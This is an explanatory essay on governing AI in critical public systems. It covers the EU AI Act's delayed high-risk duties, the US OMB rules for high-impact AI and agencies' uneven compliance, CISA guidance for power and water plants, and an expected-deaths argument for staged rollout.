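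People may have less time to oversee AI systems. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). CISA warns that operators who rely on AI can lose the ability to run equipment by hand and can miss safety problems that the AI has missed.

An organisation can test its own reviewers by adding cases with known errors to their queue and counting how many errors they catch. Without such a test, requiring a person to approve every decision is weak evidence of safety.

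### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The AI Act allows most risky uses but attaches duties to them. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Annex I lists the product laws, which cover medical devices, lifts and toys. These are the main entries for critical systems:

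| Sector | High-risk uses | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity | 2 December 2027 |
| Benefits | Judging eligibility for essential public benefits and services; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them | 2 December 2027 |
| Credit and insurance | Assessing a person's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud; assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
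| Health | Triage of emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
| Health | Medical devices that need an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have been high-risk under the Act, because it was a learned model that helped check people's eligibility for welfare. Robodebt and Michigan's fraud software, the two welfare systems that did the most harm, would probably fall outside the Act altogether, because officials wrote their rules.

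Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. Under Article 14, developers must design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. They must also make overseers aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. After launch, the developer must collect data on its performance. Organisations that use the system must monitor it and suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights.

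The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets no minimum. That is sensible for a law that covers uses as different as lifts and loans, but a company can't tell from it whether a model that misses 40% of sepsis cases is good enough. The technical standards that are supposed to supply the detail are late.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed those duties by 16 months and the duties for products by 12 months. Legal 500 still gave the new dates on 20 November 2026 and advised companies not to count on a further extension, because the dates do not depend on when the standards appear.

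TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president, argued that standards and guidelines should be ready before the duties apply, and denied that the EU was backing down. Countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most*, thought companies could not realistically have met the original date.

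The main argument against the delay is that systems already on the market when the high-risk duties take effect will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, on hiring software, which may remain exempt indefinitely if a company starts selling it before December 2027. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that this gives companies a reason to launch their riskiest systems early.

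Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring the existing high-risk systems they use into compliance, according to Modulos, which sells AI governance software. A welfare agency that installed a fraud model in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years without meeting the duties, while Michigan's software made automatic fraud findings for less than two years.

The exemption may also discourage improvements, because a major redesign brings the system under the Act. A company with a weak model, like Epic's first sepsis model, might choose small fixes over the complete replacement that patients need.

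Some critics think the EU should have relaxed the Act's requirements. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment postponed this problem without fixing it.

The delay is easier to justify than the exemption. Companies can't show that they meet standards that don't exist yet, but once the standards exist, a model launched in 2027 can harm people just as much as one launched in 2028. The EU could have kept the delay and given private companies a final deadline too.

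### The US rules for high-impact AI

US agencies must follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It directs agencies to adopt AI faster but sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that safety-critical functions of infrastructure, medical diagnosis, and decisions about federal benefits and loans are high-impact. It excludes software that follows only human-written rules, so it would not cover a federal version of Michigan's system.

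Before using high-impact AI, an agency has to test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If the supplier won't share the model, the agency can query it and study the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone who did not help develop the system, much as bank regulators expect independent challenge of a bank's models. An official then signs to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency has to monitor it, train its operators and, where appropriate, offer people a timely human review and an appeal.

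An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. Pilots of limited size and duration are exempt, though agencies should let people opt out where possible. Amsterdam's live pilot might have qualified for this exemption, even though some of its applicants could have faced an unnecessary investigation.

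Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices, and they must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply. This duty is firmer than any the EU currently applies to high-risk systems, but it covers only the federal government's own AI. The memorandum also gives the public no legal rights, so a person harmed by a non-compliant system probably can't sue under it.

### What agencies had reported by late 2026

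Agencies disclosed about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and classified about 430 of them (12%) as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They presumed another 110 to be high-impact but then decided they were not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called this test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

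Friedler's question also fits the evidence on human review better. If staff accept 80% of a program's answers without checking, the program effectively makes most of the decisions, even if the agency calls its output advice.

Agencies' responses to the deadline varied widely. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four others. The Department of Labor said it had paused or stopped every use that fell short. The Department of Energy relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses, so the requirements no longer applied to them. It also had one of the few waivers, for a document-search tool that it did not consider high-impact.

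The Department of Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, published its updated AI inventory about three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that one of the department's agencies downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the risk information it had published. The Justice Department still had no updated inventory in August. Its January version listed nine deployed high-impact uses at the FBI, which had not completed any of the required practices for any of them, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026).

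Auditors found similar gaps when the Treasury's tax inspector examined five high-impact uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data quality testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). IRS staff said they had checked the data, so some checks may have been done but not recorded. At the Small Business Administration, managers said a pilot to detect loan fraud was not high-impact, although it could flag loans as fraudulent. The agency's inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*.

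These reports mostly describe missing paperwork and disputed labels, so they provide little evidence of whether the systems work. But they show a weakness in the duty to stop. The agency that wants to keep a system also decides whether the duty applies to it, and relabeling a system is easier than testing it. The EU has a partial remedy. Under the deal negotiators reached in May 2026, a company that considers its system exempt from high-risk status must still register it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. Outsiders can at least find the system and question the exemption.

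### Power and water systems

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the opening of valves in a water plant. In December 2025, CISA and its partners published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology. This guidance is the closest thing to a common rule for AI in power and water systems.

The guidance sets its firmest limit on large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for this equipment. They can invent plausible but false information, and an operator who acts on it could damage machinery or create unsafe conditions. The guidance places language models mainly in business offices, where they can work on data exported from the plant. Smaller predictive models are more typical near the machines, where they can, for example, detect that a pump is starting to fail.

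CISA advises particular caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It recommends keeping a person involved in active control. It also recommends sending data out of the plant to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to the plant's network, which limits what a faulty model can do.

Operators should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. If they choose AI, they should test it on separate equipment, then on a realistic system that is not in service, and only then in the working plant. They should also keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and ask suppliers for a way to switch off AI features.

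The guidance acknowledges that existing technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing, that AI may not meet the safety standards infrastructure requires, and that nobody knows whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use. It does not cover fairness or bias. A model that decides which districts lose power first could pass every safety check in the guidance and still cut off the same poor neighbourhood each time.

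### When withholding a system does harm

The main objection to all these limits is that existing practice also harms people. If Waymo's figures are right, human drivers have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. Sometimes there is no careful human alternative. FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026) reports that the agency running Medicare and Medicaid, the US health insurance programmes for older people and people on low incomes, processes 4 to 5 million claims a day with about 500 fraud investigators. To check every claim, each investigator would have to review at least 8,000 a day.

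Delay can hurt benefit claimants too. FedTech reports that an automated system helped the VA cut its average time to process a claim from 141 days to 81. The department said it decided 94% of individual issues correctly but only 83% of whole claims, so about one claim in six contained an error. The two figures fit together if a typical claim contains three issues and errors are independent, since $0.94^3 \approx 0.83$. Whether veterans are better off depends on how accurate the department was before it used the system, which these figures do not show.

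The first reply to the objection is that regulators should compare a new system with current practice. OMB already requires an agency's impact assessment to compare the expected benefits of AI with the agency's existing processes and to consider the effects of not using AI. The comparison can favour either side, and in Amsterdam it counted against the model.

The second reply is staged use. Suppose 10 patients a month die of a condition at a group of hospitals. A new system would reduce this to 6 if it works, but a hidden flaw would raise it to 30. If $q$ is the probability that it works, introducing it everywhere changes the expected number of deaths each month by

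$$-4q + 20(1-q) = 20 - 24q$$

Deaths fall only if $q$ is above 83%. If $q$ is 90%, waiting causes an average of 1.6 more deaths a month, so the objection is right. If $q$ is 80%, introducing the system everywhere causes 0.8 more deaths a month.

At 80%, the hospitals could instead try the system in a tenth of their wards for three months, with an expected loss of about 0.24 lives in total. The expected number of deaths in those wards is about two if the system works and nine if it is flawed, so the death count would usually be enough to tell which is true. If the system works, the hospitals can introduce it everywhere and save four lives a month.

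A small trial can still miss failures that appear only at scale, such as Waymo's queue of stranded cars. Each increase in scale therefore needs its own test.

Staged use also depends on reversibility, the third reply. If hospitals have dismissed the staff who ran the old process and need a year to replace them, a flawed system in every ward would kill another 240 people before the hospitals could remove it. In a tenth of the wards, it would kill 24. Regulators can accept weaker evidence for a system that its owner can switch off the same day than for one that replaces the only people who know how to do the work.
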